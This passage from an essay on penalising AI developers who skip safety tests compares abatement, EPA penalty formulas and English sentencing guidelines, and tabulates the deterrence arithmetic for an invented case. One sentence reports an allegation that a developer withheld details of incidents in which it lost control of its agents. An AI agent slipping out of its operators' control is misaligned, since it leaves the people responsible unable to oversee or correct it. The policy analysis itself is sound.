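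For those people, an order to remove the danger may be more useful than money. California seeks this remedy, called abatement, in its nuisance claim against OpenAI. Abatement has worked before for harm that was hard to trace. In 2019, three former makers of lead paint agreed to pay $305 million to settle a nuisance case brought by California cities and counties. The money was for dealing with old paint in homes, and the governments had not had to prove which company's paint was on which wall.

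Abatement can protect the public without anyone measuring the gain or the harm, but it is a weak deterrent. In the cheap-test variant, a court might order the developer to run the missing test, which would cost it the $200,000 it had saved. If courts did this only a quarter of the time, the developer would expect to keep $150,000 by skipping the test. Abatement may also come too late if the developer has already released the model for download, because it can't recall people's copies. The court also has to know what needs fixing, and California alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents in which it had lost control of its agents.

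### Gain as the floor, with a sum for danger

A sanction can also combine the two measures, as the EPA's penalties do. Under *A Framework for Statute-Specific Approaches to Penalty Assessments* (EPA, 1984), officials add a "gravity component" to the violator's gain. The EPA kept both parts in its penalty policy for vehicles and engines (EPA, 2021).

The gravity component doesn't require a victim. Officials base it mainly on the risk at the time of the violation and any harm that followed, and under the framework the risk may be more serious than the actual harm. They also consider how important the broken requirement was. If a warning label is the only thing protecting people from a chemical, leaving it off should lead to a high penalty, however little the label would have cost. By the same reasoning, skipping a $200,000 test could lead to a large gravity component if the test was the only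 way to find out whether a model could help somebody build a weapon.

The Sentencing Council uses a similar structure for companies that break health and safety law in England and Wales. Its guideline treats creating a risk as the offence, so prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone was hurt. Judges place the risk in one of four categories based on how serious the harm could have been and how likely it was, and they may choose a higher category if many people were exposed. They also consider the company's culpability and turnover. They normally add any measurable gain to the fine, because it should not be cheaper to break the law than to take precautions.

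For a large company that deliberately created a remote risk of the most serious kind, the starting point is £1 million, or £2 million if the judge moves up a category because many people were exposed. The judge would then add the company's gain. A careless company with low culpability would start at £100,000 in that higher category, even if it had gained nothing. These amounts are far too small for the main case, although the guideline allows judges to exceed them for very large organisations.

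The table applies a two-part sanction to all three versions of the invented case, with the sum for danger set equal to the expected harm. It compares a floor equal to the gain with one adjusted for the one in four chance of a sanction.

| | Main case | Thin-loss variant | Cheap-test variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | $200 million | $200 million | $200,000 |
| Sum for danger or loss | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
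| **Gain plus that sum** | $300 million | $300 million | $100.2 million |
| Average cost to the developer | $75 million | $75 million | $25.05 million |
| Developer's choice | Skips the tests | Skips the tests | Runs the test |
| **Gain ÷ 0.25, plus that sum** | $900 million | $900 million | $100.8 million |
| Average cost to the developer | $225 million | $225 million | $25.2 million |
| Developer's choice | Runs the tests | Runs the tests | Runs the test |

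Both forms treat the cheap-test variant as a serious offence, but only the higher floor deters the developer in the other two. Its drawback is that the developer pays $600 million extra because the regulator misses most shortcuts. The sum added for danger also leaves a small margin for error in estimating the gain. If the regulator underestimated the gain in the main case by 10%, the floor would fall to $720 million, but the added $100 million would bring the total to $820 million, just enough to deter.

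In the thin-loss variant, the added $100 million is the users' actual loss, so a court could order the developer to credit $2 to each account. The developer should not have to compensate those users again. In the main case and the cheap-test variant, there is no loss to repay unless the disaster happens, and the money could go to the treasury or pay for independent testing.

A developer that ran its tests on the wrong model would owe nothing under the floor, but it would still owe something for the danger. The amount would depend on the penalty system. EPA staff may reduce the gravity component by up to 20% on their own authority if a violator was less to blame, and by more than 30% only in extraordinary circumstances. A 20% reduction would lower the careless developer's penalty from $100 million to $80 million. The Sentencing Council's starting point for low culpability is a twentieth of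 the one for a deliberate breach, which would lower the penalty to $5 million. The $5 million is closer to what most retributivists would think an honest mistake deserves.

A regulator still has to set the sum for danger when nobody knows the probability of a disaster. EPA admits that putting a dollar figure on a violation's gravity is "an essentially subjective process", but thinks officials can usually judge fairly accurately which violations are more serious. Davis took much the same view of crimes and prison terms. An AI regulator could therefore rank shortcuts by the danger they create and attach a fixed sum to each rank.

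The sanction would not have to be exact to make the developer run the tests. If the chance of disaster were anywhere between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 300, the expected harm would be between $50 million and $333 million. With the higher floor, the sanction would range from $850 million to about $1.13 billion in the main case and from about $51 million to $334 million in the cheap-test variant. Even the lowest amount in each range would be enough.
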